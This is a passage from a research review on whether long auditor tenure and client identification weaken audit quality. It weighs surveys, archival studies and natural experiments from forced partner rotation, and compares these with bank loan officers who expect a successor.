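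Veltrop and de Haan report that supervisors who identified more with the sector did their jobs less well, but this finding is fragile. The plain correlation between identification and performance was −0.05, close to zero. The relationship became clearer, with a regression coefficient of −0.17, only when the researchers compared supervisors who identified equally with their own profession. This adjustment is defensible, because supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, which went with better performance and could hide the harm. Still, the result depends on the adjustment, and the researchers also removed three outlying respondents from the analysis.

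The study also did not measure leniency, although Veltrop and de Haan write that former industry staff are more lenient. It measured job performance, and because the questionnaire was anonymous, the researchers could not obtain managers' ratings. They instead asked supervisors to estimate how their boss would rate them on matters such as completing assigned duties. The average estimate was 6.06 out of 7, and the estimates correlated only weakly (0.17) with the supervisors' formal yearly evaluations. A supervisor who is tough on banks could score badly for late paperwork, and a lenient one could score well if the boss values calm relations.

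They also argue against rotating staff because, they say, supervisors' identification with the industry does not change with their years at the authority. But in their own regression, supervisors with longer service identified more with the sector. The coefficient of 0.14 is statistically significant and not far below the 0.18 for earlier years in the industry. Ten more years as a supervisor went with about a quarter of a point more identification on the seven-point scale. That difference is small, and it concerns years of supervising in general, which may include many different banks.

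### Professional identity as a counterweight

Reviewers can also identify with their profession, and several of these researchers hoped that this would offset identification with the client. The results differ between studies that measured how strong the professional identity was and studies that reminded participants of it.

| Study | Professional identity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bamber and Iyer | Strength, from answers | Auditors with a stronger identity gave way less |
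| Öhman and Svanberg | Strength, from answers | No link with giving way or with lapses in audit work |
| Bauer, thesis | Strength, from answers | No link with agreement, even when auditors had the identity in mind |
| Bauer, 2015 | Brought to mind by the experimenter | Client identity no longer increased agreement |
| Veltrop and de Haan | Strength, from answers | Supervisors with a strong identity performed about equally well however much they identified with the sector |

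Bauer explains the mixed results by suggesting that an identity affects behavior only when it is active in a person's mind. An auditor may be proud of the profession and still not think about it while discussing a figure with a client's accountant. This fits the two experiments, his own and Burt and Libby's, in which bringing the identity to mind made a difference. It does not explain why a strong identity alone seemed to help the supervisors in the Netherlands.

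The Dutch effect was fairly large. Among supervisors whose professional identity was one standard deviation weaker than average, each standard deviation of identification with the sector went with performance about 0.37 standard deviations lower. Among those whose professional identity was one standard deviation stronger than average, performance was only about 0.03 lower. Veltrop and de Haan note that a respondent's general habits of answering can create a simple correlation but not a difference of this kind. The difference is therefore more trustworthy than the overall link between identification and performance, though supervisors still rated their own performance.

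Based on their results, Veltrop and de Haan recommend introductory programs, follow-up courses and professional groups for supervisors, and Bauer describes heightening professional identity as a cost-effective alternative to rotation. But the experiments tested the immediate effect on a new case, and an auditor who has read the same reminder at the top of fifty files may no longer take it in. Auditors reminded of their professional ideals may also guess which answer the experimenter hopes to get.

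### From years of service to leniency

The link from identification to leniency is the better supported one. Surveys in two countries found it, and Bauer's experiments show that identification can precede leniency, at least where the facts are ambiguous.

The link from tenure to identification is the weakest. Öhman and Svanberg found that auditors with longer engagements identified more with their clients, and they suggest rotation as a remedy. Their respondents had worked for their largest client for ten years on average, so the survey covers long relationships. The importance of the client made no difference, which suggests that the attachment did not come from fear of losing a valuable account. But a selection effect could produce the same result. An auditor who dislikes a client may ask for another, and a client may replace an auditor it finds difficult, so the pairs that last ten years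 may be the ones that got along from the start. The researchers measured identification only once and did not assign tenure at random, so they can't rule this out. Bauer's work also suggests that identification may not take years to form.

Even if both links are real, their combined effect may be small. Veltrop and de Haan estimate that earlier industry service, acting through identification, lowers performance by 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of service. That is about 0.02 points on their seven-point scale for an extra six years in the industry. Two positive correlations in a chain guarantee that the first and last variables are positively correlated only if the squares of the two correlations add up to more than one. For two correlations of 0.3, which would be respectable in this field, the squares add up to 0.18.

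Long service also brings experience, and more experienced auditors gave in to clients less in both the American and the Swedish surveys. An extra year could therefore make an auditor both more attached to the client and harder to persuade, and the surveys do not show which effect is larger.

### Proper answers and imagined clients

Auditors know they are supposed to be independent. Those anxious to look proper will play down any attachment to a client and claim to stand firm in a dispute, while franker colleagues will admit to both attachment and compromise. The two answers will therefore correlate across the sample even if attachment has never changed a judgment. The same habit could make professional identity look protective, since auditors are also supposed to value their profession. Bauer's results avoid this problem because the client identity was assigned by experiment, which is the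 main reason to give them more weight than the surveys'.

About three-quarters of the Swedish auditors did not return a complete questionnaire, which adds another uncertainty because nobody knows how they would have answered. They may have included the most overworked auditors or those who found the questions insulting.

Questionnaires also miss any softening of judgment that reviewers don't notice in themselves. Case exercises are better at detecting it because respondents judge a file rather than their own objectivity.

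However, an imagined dispute has no finance director waiting for an answer, no approaching deadline and no risk of a lawsuit. In practice, an auditor may discuss a correction with the client for weeks, trade it against another one or defer to a senior colleague who reviews the file. The exercises record only the position an auditor would take before any of this happens, while the published accounts depend on the outcome.

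## Audit records: does work get worse the longer an auditor stays?

Every listed company publishes its accounts once a year with a report from its audit firm, so researchers can count how many years a firm has served each client and check whether the accounts get worse over time. Unlike the questionnaires, these records cover real audits, in which firms earn fees and risk being sued. Most studies find the weakest audits in the first two or three years of a relationship, and only a few find a decline later. However, much of this pattern may come from differences between the clients that auditors keep and those they lose.

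### Five yardsticks for an audit

Nobody outside the audit can see how well an auditor worked, so researchers use substitutes. The most common one is based on accruals, the entries that account for the difference between a company's profit and the cash it took in. A sale on credit adds to profit before the customer pays, and an allowance for bad debts reduces profit before any customer defaults. Managers have to estimate many of these entries, which gives them room to flatter the results, though a strict auditor leaves them less room to do so.

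To separate flattering accruals from ordinary ones, researchers predict what a company's accruals ought to be. The basic model, which the accounting researcher Jennifer Jones published in 1991, uses two predictors. One is the change in sales, because customers usually owe a growing company more. The other is property, plant and equipment, because these assets wear out, and the charge for wear lowers profit without using any cash:

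accruals = a + b × (change in sales) + c × (property, plant and equipment) + residual

Researchers divide every term, including a, by the company's total assets at the start of the year to compare large and small companies. They often estimate a, b and c from other companies in the same industry. The residual, which researchers call discretionary or abnormal accruals, is the difference between reported and predicted accruals. If the model predicts accruals of 2% of assets and the company reports 7%, its discretionary accruals are 5% of assets, and researchers suspect that managers have inflated the profit.

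That suspicion can be wrong, because the residual includes everything the model leaves out. A company that gives its customers longer to pay, for sound commercial reasons, can have the same residual as one that invents sales. In *Auditor tenure and rotation*, a review of this research, Lennox (2014) adds that published accounts depend on the manager as well as the auditor. An honest manager can produce good accounts under a careless auditor. An auditor who distrusts the manager has reason to test more, so some of the most thorough audits may be of the most doubtful accounts.

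Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are more concrete, since each one shows that an auditor let an error through. But restatements also increase when a careful new auditor finds old mistakes, so a rise may mean that auditing has improved. Proven fraud, usually a case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took enforcement action, leaves less room for doubt, but such cases are rare and the regulator chooses which companies to pursue.

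A going-concern opinion is an auditor's warning that a company may not be able to stay in business. If a company goes bankrupt and its last audit report contained no such warning, researchers count the report as a failure. This measure is useful because the auditor alone decides whether to warn, and most managers don't want a warning. But some bankruptcies surprise everyone, and an auditor who warned every client would have no failures by this measure.

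Audit firms also have their own reviewers grade finished files. These grades come closest to measuring the work itself, because the reviewers see what the auditor tested and how. But the grades are still opinions, and they come from the auditor's colleagues, so familiarity may soften them too.

### Weak first years

*Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) examined whether auditors had issued going-concern warnings about companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998. Auditors in their early years with a client failed to warn significantly more often than those who had served the client longer. The SEC had asked for research because it feared that long tenure caused failures, and this result is evidence against that.

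Studies of accruals found similar results. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared clients of the six largest audit firms of the time, matched by industry and size. Financial reports were weaker when the auditor had served for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight. They were no worse at nine or more years than at four to eight. Lennox reports that Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) found accruals became less extreme as tenure lengthened. Both profit-raising and profit-lowering accruals shrank, so the result does not simply reflect older clients becoming more cautious.

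In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), Carcello and Nagy compared companies cited for fraudulent reporting from 1990 through 2001 with a matched set of other companies, and then with all the other companies for which they had data. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's relationship with a company. They found no evidence that it was more likely after long tenure, which they defined as more than nine years.

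The obvious explanation is that auditors learn about a client over time, and a dishonest manager may take advantage of a new auditor's lack of knowledge. But the early weakness does not appear in every study. *Auditor Tenure and Going Concern Opinions for Bankrupt Clients* repeated the bankruptcy test on 401 American companies that failed between 2002 and 2008. It found no significant link between tenure and missed warnings among clients of the four largest firms, even with a statistical model that allowed missed warnings to fall at first and rise later. These bankruptcies came after the accounting scandals and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when large firms may have become more careful with new clients.

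Investors seem to trust long-serving auditors more, which matters because DeAngelo defined audit quality by how the market assesses it. Lennox describes a 2004 study by Mansi and colleagues in which bondholders accepted lower returns from companies with long-serving auditors. Ghosh and Moon (2005) found that share prices responded more strongly to the earnings of such companies. But investors cannot see the audit files, and may instead be rewarding companies that have long been stable.

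### Old clients and new clients

An auditor's newest clients include many companies that have just left, or been dropped by, another auditor. Lennox cites evidence that companies change auditors more often when they manipulate their earnings or look for a firm that will approve their accounts. Auditors are also more likely to resign from clients with poor reporting. Troubled companies are therefore often in the early years with an auditor and seldom stay with one for fifteen years. Poor accounts may be a cause of short tenure rather than a result of it.

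This selection effect can hide a real decline. In an invented example, an audit firm starts with 80 sound clients and 20 shaky ones, and by year 15 most of the shaky ones have left.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 15, auditor unchanged | Year 15, auditor more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound clients | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Shaky clients | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Sound clients with misstated accounts | 5% | 5% | 7.5% |
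| Shaky clients with misstated accounts | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| All clients with misstated accounts | 10% | 6.3% | 9.4% |

In the middle column, the auditor's work has not changed, but the share of misstated accounts has fallen by more than a third because of which clients left. In the last column, the auditor has softened so much that each kind of client misstates its accounts 50% more often. The overall share of misstated accounts is still slightly lower than in year 1, so a researcher who compared only the averages would report that long tenure does no harm.

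Softer judgment can also remove some of the evidence that it has softened. An auditor who has stopped questioning a client's figures produces few corrections, and if nobody else finds the errors, the company restates nothing and no regulator opens a case. Accruals avoid this problem because researchers calculate them from the published accounts whether or not anyone has found an error, but they are also the least informative measure of the auditor.

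Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, tested how much of the usual link between tenure and audit quality comes from selection. They showed that client-auditor pairs with long relationships differed from those with short ones at the outset, before tenure could have had any effect, in ways that also affect measures of audit quality. When they compared each pair's later years only with its own earlier years, they found no evidence that audit quality changed with tenure.

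This is the best reason to doubt the older results. If selection explains the weak early years, they are poor evidence that auditors learn, and the lack of decline among old clients is poor evidence that auditors stay strict. The new analysis has limits too. A pair's tenure, the company's age and the calendar year all increase together, so it is hard to separate the effect of tenure from the effects of company aging or rule changes. Learning and softening could also cancel out within a pair, just as they can in an average.

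If audit quality stays flat as tenure grows, that may therefore be a worse sign than it looks. Patterson, Smith and Tiras (2019), in *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection*, use a theoretical model in which an auditor decides how much to test and a manager decides whether to commit fraud. They point out that a critic of long tenure only has to show that a continuing auditor's advantage over a new one is smaller than it should be, not that the continuing auditor does worse. To show this, researchers need to know how much an independent auditor would have improved with experience, and none of the five yardsticks measures that.

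### Signs of decline

A few studies do find worse audits late in a relationship. Davis, Soo and Trompeter (2009) argued that large accruals are not suspicious in themselves, so they looked for companies that used accruals to reach or beat analysts' profit forecasts. Lennox reports that this happened more often early and late in a relationship than in the middle. The pattern appeared only before Sarbanes-Oxley. According to Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, Chu, Church and Zhang (2012) found that companies with longer-serving auditors set aside less for bad debts. A smaller allowance raises reported profit, but an old company with reliable customers may need less.

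In *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015) studied internal reviews of 265 American audits, provided by one of the four largest audit firms. The reviewers had checked 55 activities in each audit and graded it as a whole. Quality was lowest in the firm's first year with a client, improved soon after, and declined somewhat when tenure became very long.

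The late decline came entirely from privately held clients. Their audits improved quickly after the first year, but after very long tenure their grades were indistinguishable from first-year grades. Audits of public companies improved slowly throughout, and were significantly better than first-year audits only when the firm had served for more than 13 years. In *Research Insights*, a series from the International Federation of Accountants, the researchers attribute the difference to the markets and regulators that watch the auditors of public companies. Public and private clients also differed when they bought other services, such as consulting, from their auditor. Public clients that did so were 7 percentage points more likely to receive a high-quality audit, while private ones were 18 points less likely.

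If that explanation is right, long tenure does harm mainly where few outsiders look at the result. The ethics code also sets no fixed limit on years of service for private clients. However, partners on public clients already had to rotate at the time of the reviews, so rotation rather than outside scrutiny could explain the difference.

The finding that first-year audits were worse is less certain than the one about private clients. The reviews date from 2003, just after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that had served Enron. Of the 120 first-year audits in the sample, 80% were of former Andersen clients. When the researchers left these out, first-year audits were no longer worse than the rest, but only about 24 remained, too few to be conclusive. First-year audits also took significantly more hours, so the new auditors had not put in less effort. The firm had deliberately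 included many risky audits, so the grades do not describe its clients as a whole.

Singer and Zhang avoided part of the selection problem by studying only companies that had restated their accounts and measuring how long each error had lasted. They counted the annual reports that contained the error, so an error corrected before the company's annual report counted as zero. A short error suggests that the auditor caught it quickly. They measured the auditor's tenure up to the year the error began, so the length of the error could not have affected the length of the tenure.

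Errors lasted longer when the auditor had been there longer. They lasted about 9.4% less time under short-tenure auditors than under medium-tenure ones, and about 6.4% more under long-tenure ones. For an error that would last two years under a medium-tenure auditor, the gap between short and long tenure is a little under four months. Each additional year of tenure lengthened errors by about 2% during the first ten years, after which the effect was no longer significant. Singer and Zhang conclude that a limit on tenure would have to be shorter than ten years to do much good.

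This result need not contradict the studies of weak first years, because a new auditor may let more errors in and still find them sooner. It fits habituation, but other explanations are possible. Some of these companies changed auditors while the error was running, and errors that began early in an auditor's tenure may have been more likely to be reviewed by a new one, because auditors are replaced more often in those years. The study does not identify who found each error, which could have been the auditor, the company or the SEC. It also leaves out errors that never came to light. If long-serving auditors miss more of those, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

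### The person and the firm

All of these studies measure how long the audit firm has served the client, but friendships form between individuals. A firm may have audited a client for forty years while nobody on the current team has worked on that audit for more than five. Firm tenure therefore measures shared history and commercial dependence better than personal closeness. American researchers had little choice but to use it, because audit reports there did not name the partner in charge when they collected their data. Australia and Taiwan did publish the names.

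Carey and Simnett (2006) used Australian data to study partners who had led the same audit for more than seven years. Lennox summarizes three results. These partners were less likely to warn that a distressed company might fail. Their clients were more likely to just beat an earnings target, which suggests that managers had adjusted the figures. But unusual accruals in working capital, such as stock and unpaid bills, showed no significant link with the partner's tenure.

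The missed warnings are the most telling of the three, because a partner who issues a warning has to defend that judgment to the managers it concerns. Missed warnings are also close to what the familiarity threat theory predicts. However, the study did not separate the partner's years with a client from the firm's, and a partner who has served a client for eight years usually belongs to a firm that has served it for at least as long. Partners who had clashed with a client's managers may also have left the account before their seventh year.

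Chen and colleagues (2008) separated the partner's tenure from the firm's, using companies in Taiwan. Discretionary accruals became smaller as either tenure lengthened, so both results suggested that experience helps. The Australian results differ, but the decline there appeared in other measures, not in accruals. A partner might become reluctant to issue a warning that could ruin a friend's company while still checking routine entries just as well.

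In the United States, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates audit firms, and found no evidence that audit quality declines on average over a partner's tenure. However, American partners must leave a client after five years, so recent data include no partner who stayed as long as the Australians did. Work seems to be weaker when a partner is new to a client, as it is when a firm is new to one. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* found that American companies' reporting was worse in a new partner's first two years than in the departing partner's last two, especially at larger clients. The audit firm stayed and kept its files, so the files apparently do not capture everything a partner learns.

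### Former auditors at the client

The closest personal tie may have nothing to do with how long anyone has audited the client. Auditors often leave to work for companies they have audited, and the remaining auditors must then check the work of a former colleague, sometimes a former boss. In a submission to the SEC, Geiger listed cases where this had coincided with scandal. At the telecommunications company Global Crossing, the vice president for finance had led the audit as a partner at Arthur Andersen. At the software company MicroStrategy, the senior audit manager from PricewaterhouseCoopers asked for the job of chief financial officer while still conducting the audit, which broke the profession's ethics rules. At HIH Insurance in Australia, the chairman, the chief financial officer and three directors had all worked for the company's audit firm.

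These cases involve several threats at once. Old colleagues may like and trust one another. The manager at MicroStrategy had a self-interest in pleasing a future employer, and may have had no particular affection for anyone there. Former auditors also know how the audit team works, including which figures it tests and how large an error has to be before it objects. A dishonest executive could use that knowledge to hide a fraud even from an auditor who is not lenient.

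A list of scandals also has no comparison group. Audit firms train many of the accountants whom companies later hire, so former auditors work in the finance departments of plenty of companies with sound accounts. A fairer test would compare executives who came from the company's current audit firm with executives who came from a rival firm. Both groups have an auditor's training, but only the first has old colleagues on the audit team. This comparison would still be imperfect, because companies choose whom to hire, and a company that expects trouble over its accounts has a motive to hire someone its auditors already trust.

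## Forced changes of auditor and loan officer as natural experiments

In most records, auditors stayed with a client for as long as both sides wanted, so selection is hard to rule out. A rule that ends the relationship on a set date removes much of that choice. If the law makes partners leave after five years, lenient and strict partners both have to go, and the client cannot keep the one it likes. Economists call this a natural experiment because something outside the researchers' control changes people's situation for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Researchers can then compare the same client just before and just after the date.

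Gipper and colleagues counted 3,852 changes of lead partner at American companies and found that 38% came before the rotation limit. Some of these early changes had an ordinary explanation, such as retirement, promotion or a sabbatical. Restatements and critical inspection findings were significantly more common than usual in the year before the unexplained changes, but not in the new partner's first year. Audit firms apparently move some partners because an audit has gone badly. A study that ignored the reasons for leaving would count those partners as evidence that short service harms audits.

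A forced change is still not a perfect experiment, because everyone knows the date in advance and because a change of reviewer does several things at once. It ends a close relationship, which is the effect that a test of the familiarity threat needs to isolate. It also discards what the old reviewer had learned. And since a successor will soon go through the files, the old reviewer has a reason to put them in order before leaving. This fear of being found out is the successor effect. The three effects should appear at different times:

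| What the change does | Before the date | After the date |
|---|---|---|
| Ends a close relationship | No effect | Judgment becomes stricter at once, then may soften again |
| Discards knowledge of the client | No effect | The new reviewer notices less at first, then recovers |
| Exposes old decisions to a successor | The old reviewer becomes stricter | The successor reports the old reviewer's mistakes |

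The timing of a forced change does not fully separate familiarity from other causes. New reviewers also have no earlier decisions of their own to defend, so their strictness may have little to do with distance from the client. And a reviewer who is about to leave may take less care over work whose results will only show later.

### American partners under the five-year rule

Gipper and colleagues ran the largest American test, using confidential data that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) collects for its inspections. They studied 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. These companies made up about 85% of the American stock market by value. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), the published study covers 2,385 forced changes of lead partner.

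The researchers used ten measures of audit quality, including accruals, restatements, going-concern warnings and inspectors' findings. They compared each client only with itself in other years, and adjusted for the calendar year and how long the audit firm had served. In a looser comparison, discretionary accruals shrank as a partner's tenure grew, which would suggest that audits were improving. That link disappeared once they adjusted for the client's risk, its operations and its time with the firm. In the strictest comparison, accruals had no relationship with partner tenure, and the test could have detected a change as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year.

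Only one of the ten measures changed. Companies announced more restatements in the two years after a change of partner, which fits the idea that a new reviewer takes a fresh look and detects more errors. But the accounts published in those two years were no less likely to contain errors, so new partners may have helped to uncover old mistakes without preventing new ones.

The evidence for this flat average is weaker for the measures closest to the auditor's own work. PCAOB inspectors and the audit firms' internal reviewers each examined only about a tenth of the audits, so tests based on their findings are less precise than the accruals test. When Gipper and colleagues counted only the major failings that internal reviewers found, the chance of one rose by 0.8 percentage points with each year of the partner's service, or about 3 points from the first year to the fifth, against an average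 rate of 8.8%. If there were no real link, one this strong would still appear by chance about one time in eleven, and with so many measures one such result is not surprising. The researchers rightly advise caution, but the result points toward softening and comes from reviewers who had read the files.

Early departures could also hide a decline in audit quality over a partner's tenure. If firms remove some partners after bad audits, those who reach their fifth year are better on average, so average quality could stay level even if individual partners were getting worse. Comparing each client with itself does not fully solve this, because the same client may have had a weak partner for two years and a strong one for five.

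### Hours, fees and shadowing

Hours and fees changed much more clearly than quality. Audit teams worked substantially more hours in a new partner's first year, then steadily fewer. Fees dropped in the first year and rose afterward. Gipper and colleagues suggest that new partners need time to learn the client's business and do not yet know its managers well enough to ask for higher fees, while clients use the change to bargain. The first-year drop in fees was significant only in cities where audit firms competed hard.

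An audit therefore becomes more profitable the longer the partner stays, which on DeAngelo's theory gives the auditor more to lose by offending the client. Over the five years, the money at stake and the personal acquaintance presumably grow together, yet measured quality stays about level. This is some evidence against both the financial threat and the familiarity threat, at least for effects large enough for those measures to detect.

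Falling hours could mean that partners have come to know the client or that they have stopped checking. Bedard and Johnstone (2010), who studied planned hours at one firm, warned that they could not tell learning from declining skepticism without a measure of quality. Gipper and colleagues had such measures, which stayed flat, and this favors learning. The lead partner's own hours fell most in the last year. Less experienced partners worked more hours than veterans at the start and cut back more sharply in years four and five. This also suggests learning, though partners who had relaxed would show the same pattern.

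At larger clients, the partners' combined hours rose in the outgoing partner's final year. The researchers read this as "shadowing", in which the next partner follows the current one before taking over. Preparation can reportedly begin up to two years ahead. After the handover, the new lead partner's hours jumped at smaller clients but not at larger ones. The published version, Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, describes these preparations as costly efforts to avoid disruption and failed audits.

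Shadowing preserves knowledge but weakens the experiment, because a successor who first meets the client alongside the old partner may adopt that partner's view of it, including which irregularities are normal. The rest of the team usually stays. The median lead partner spent 293 hours a year on a client, about 4.5% of the team's total, so the rule replaces one person and leaves most of the working relationship in place. This may partly explain why the fresh look is missing.

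Smaller American studies have mixed results. Gipper and colleagues report that Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) inferred partner changes from partners' names in companies' replies to SEC letters. Laurion and colleagues found more announced restatements after a change, which they interpreted as the effect of a fresh look. Litt and colleagues (2014) instead found weaker reporting after a change, judging by accruals and going-concern warnings. However, they had to assume that partners left only after five years, and the PCAOB data show that more than a third left sooner.

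Whited and three colleagues searched for disclosed partner changes instead of guessing which ones were forced. According to CPA Practice Advisor, they searched 1.3 million SEC filings for companies that said they had changed partners to comply with the five-year limit, and added a few cases from SEC letters. They found 171 forced changes between 2003 and 2019. Audit quality did not decline as partners approached the limit or improve afterward, and there was some evidence of more material misstatements in the new partner's first year or years. The researchers urge caution because there were so few cases and misstatements. Companies that explain a partner change to investors may also be unusual in other ways. Still, the result fits the loss-of-knowledge account and does not support the idea that a fresh look improves audits.

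### Whether five years is too short

Gipper and colleagues suggest that the five-year limit, together with American oversight, may be enough to prevent a serious decline. The results would be just as flat if partners never softened at all. Their data cannot distinguish these explanations, because no partner in the sample served beyond the limit.

Studies of partners with longer terms offer some evidence that decline comes later. The missed warnings in Australia came from partners who had served more than seven years. Fitzgerald, Omer and Thompson (2015) studied American not-for-profit organizations, where the law does not limit a partner's term but audit firms generally have a policy of moving partners after seven years. Gipper and colleagues describe that study's results, which concern auditors' opinions on internal controls, as consistent with partners being captured. The law did not set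 when partners' terms ended in either study, so selection could affect both.

Softening might also come much sooner than the rule assumes. Paid volunteers in Moore and colleagues' experiments leaned toward a client within an hour, and Bauer's auditors identified with a client they had never met. If most of the softening happens in the first year, when the partner is also learning fastest, the two effects could cancel out, and later years would look flat because nothing further was changing. Replacing the partner would also reveal little, since the successor would soon lean the same way.

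Five years is therefore long enough for researchers to detect softening that builds steadily from the start, unless learning hides it, but too short for softening that takes a decade to appear. The length of the American rule matters less for softening that appears almost at once, because detecting it requires comparison with a reviewer who has no tie at all.

### Corrections that auditors made clients accept

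Chinese data include audit adjustments, which American researchers usually lack. These are corrections that an auditor gets a client to make before publishing its accounts. If managers draft a profit of 50 million yuan and the auditor insists on writing off 6 million of unsellable stock, the published profit is 44 million and the adjustment is 6 million. Accruals reflect only the final figure, but an adjustment shows that the auditor found a problem and had it corrected.

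Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used these adjustments to study forced partner changes in China. They concluded that audits were better in the years immediately surrounding the change. Improvement after the change could come from the end of closeness, a fresh look or a newcomer having no earlier decisions to defend. But audits also improved before the old partner left, when the relationship was still as close as it had ever been. The successor effect, unlike the end of closeness, can explain that earlier improvement. Lennox and colleagues similarly describe a "positive peer review effect" as one of the benefits that supporters of rotation claim.

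Adjustments are also an imperfect measure. An auditor can only correct errors that are in the draft, so if managers expect a stricter newcomer and clean up their draft first, an improvement in the audit might not show. Managers might instead misstate more, hoping that someone who does not yet know the business will miss it, and corrections would then rise even if the newcomer were no stricter than the old partner. A new partner may also demand corrections that a better-informed one would know are unnecessary.

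Another Chinese study may explain why results differ between countries. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) followed 273 listed companies through forced changes of audit partner between 2004 and 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after a change, mostly in provinces where legal institutions were weak and the audit market was not dominated by a few large firms. It did not improve where legal institutions were more developed or a few large firms dominated. The United States has strong courts and a few dominant audit firms, so on this evidence we should expect a small effect there. American partners may still soften, but lawsuits and inspections may limit how much they can let through.

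Some studies outside the United States found that audit quality improved, but Chi, Huang, Liao and Xie (2009) found no change after mandatory partner rotation in Taiwan, according to Gipper and colleagues. Accruals in Taiwan had also become smaller as partners served longer, so neither result suggests that long service there did much harm to audit quality.

In China, a partner can return to a former client after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* compares cases in which a partner returned with cases in which none did. Clients that had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended were more likely to get their old partner back. Returning partners then treated these clients more favorably, as measured by how often they issued a critical audit opinion. Returning is a choice, so this comparison lacks the advantage of a fixed date, and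 a partner who knows the company may have good reason to be satisfied with its accounts. Still, it looks bad when a newcomer makes large corrections and the old partner then comes back and issues fewer critical opinions. This sequence also suggests that a short break may not end a close relationship, and that a successor has less reason to expose someone who is about to return.

### Changing the whole firm

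Replacing the audit firm ends the relationship more completely than replacing a partner, since the new firm inherits no team and no earlier opinions, but it also loses far more knowledge of the client. Gipper and colleagues' data include 431 changes of firm. In the first year, the new firms charged substantially less than their predecessors and worked many more hours. They were more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's internal controls, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find fault with their audits.

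Those two results can both be true, because a newcomer can find problems that the old firm had come to accept and still do an incomplete audit. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, a new firm may judge what it sees more severely while noticing less. Gipper and colleagues attribute both results to unfamiliarity with the client and the work of setting up new procedures. When the lead partner and the reviewing partner left together, the effects were similar but much smaller, and the client was more likely to announce a restatement in the new team's first year.

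No American rule forced these switches, so selection bias is again a concern. Research from countries that force companies to change audit firms deals mostly with cost and auditors' knowledge of their clients. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2010) studied audit hours and fees around mandatory changes in South Korea and found discounted fees and extra start-up work. Italy has also long required listed companies to change audit firms. Cameran and colleagues (2014) combined public data on Italian fees with confidential data on hours from many audit firms. Gipper and colleagues count their findings among those suggesting that auditors gain from experience with a client.

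The European Union's newer ten-year limit is a weaker natural experiment than it may appear. CPA Practice Advisor describes it as an obligation to invite bids from other firms after ten years. A company that can extend its auditor's term has some choice over when to change auditors, and a company that must change can still choose the replacement, which might be a firm whose people it already knows. A study can therefore show what happened at companies that switched, but it must also account for those that did not.

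### Loan officers who expect a successor

Bank records separate the successor effect from the others more cleanly than audit records do. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank that lent to small and medium-sized companies in Argentina. Each loan officer recommended how much to lend to a company and then rated its risk every month, from 1 for the safest to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 were for companies already in default, but officers used their own judgment in choosing among 1, 2 and 3. Bank policy recommended that an officer spend at most three years with the same company, but the bank did not always enforce this. Of the relationships that reached 34 months, 58% ended within the next three months, so officers could expect a move around then but not be sure of it.

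The researchers measured how well the officers' ratings predicted default within a year. They controlled for the ratings that other banks gave the same company in the same month, so that bad news every lender knew could not distort the result. At the end of an officer's first year with a company, companies rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default than companies rated 1. By the end of the second year, that gap had vanished. It then reopened to 28 points as the three-year date approached. Ratings also grew more optimistic during the first two years, and officers marked companies down in the third.

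Officers whom the bank left in place had shown the same change in the months before the date, so the threat of replacement, rather than the replacement itself, must have caused it. The pattern did not appear in the average ratings from other banks, or in those that a computer program at the bank gave the companies based on their accounts, repayment records and collateral. An officer who was simply learning would have improved gradually and kept improving after the date.

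Officers had good reason to report bad news themselves. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year lost about 15% of the companies in his or her care. If a successor exposed the problem, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors who downgraded a company in their first six months suffered no harm, because nobody blamed them for the loan. Downgrades were ten times as common in the third year as after the handover, which suggests that most officers reported problems before they were replaced. The version that Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) published in the *Journal of Finance* adds that the bank's lending came to depend more on what officers reported.

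The first two years look like a familiarity threat, since an officer visits a company, gets to know its managers, and gives ratings that become kinder and less informative. But Hertzberg and colleagues infer that officers kept gathering facts and withheld the bad ones. The computer's ratings, which needed fresh information from the officer every month, stayed equally informative throughout, and an officer who had sincerely come to trust a borrower would have no reason to change the rating just because a rotation was near. The inference is good but not certain, because the prospect of a successor might also make an officer look again at a company whose troubles he or she had half excused.

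Around a forced change of loan officer at this bank, the departing and arriving officers' ratings predicted default equally well, although the departing officer had three years of contact with the company and the arriving one had none. So once the successor effect was in effect, the researchers could measure no further gain from ending the close relationship and no harm from losing the departing officer's knowledge.

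Loan officers were also judging their own decisions, since they had recommended the loans. The optimism was greater where an officer had expanded lending the most, and it did not appear among the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled. Both results suggest that officers were optimistic because they feared for their careers, not because they liked the borrowers. An auditor does not choose the client's accounting but does have earlier opinions to defend, so the comparison with loan officers fits an audit partner in the fourth year with a client better than one in the first.

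### Loans that a successor could not check

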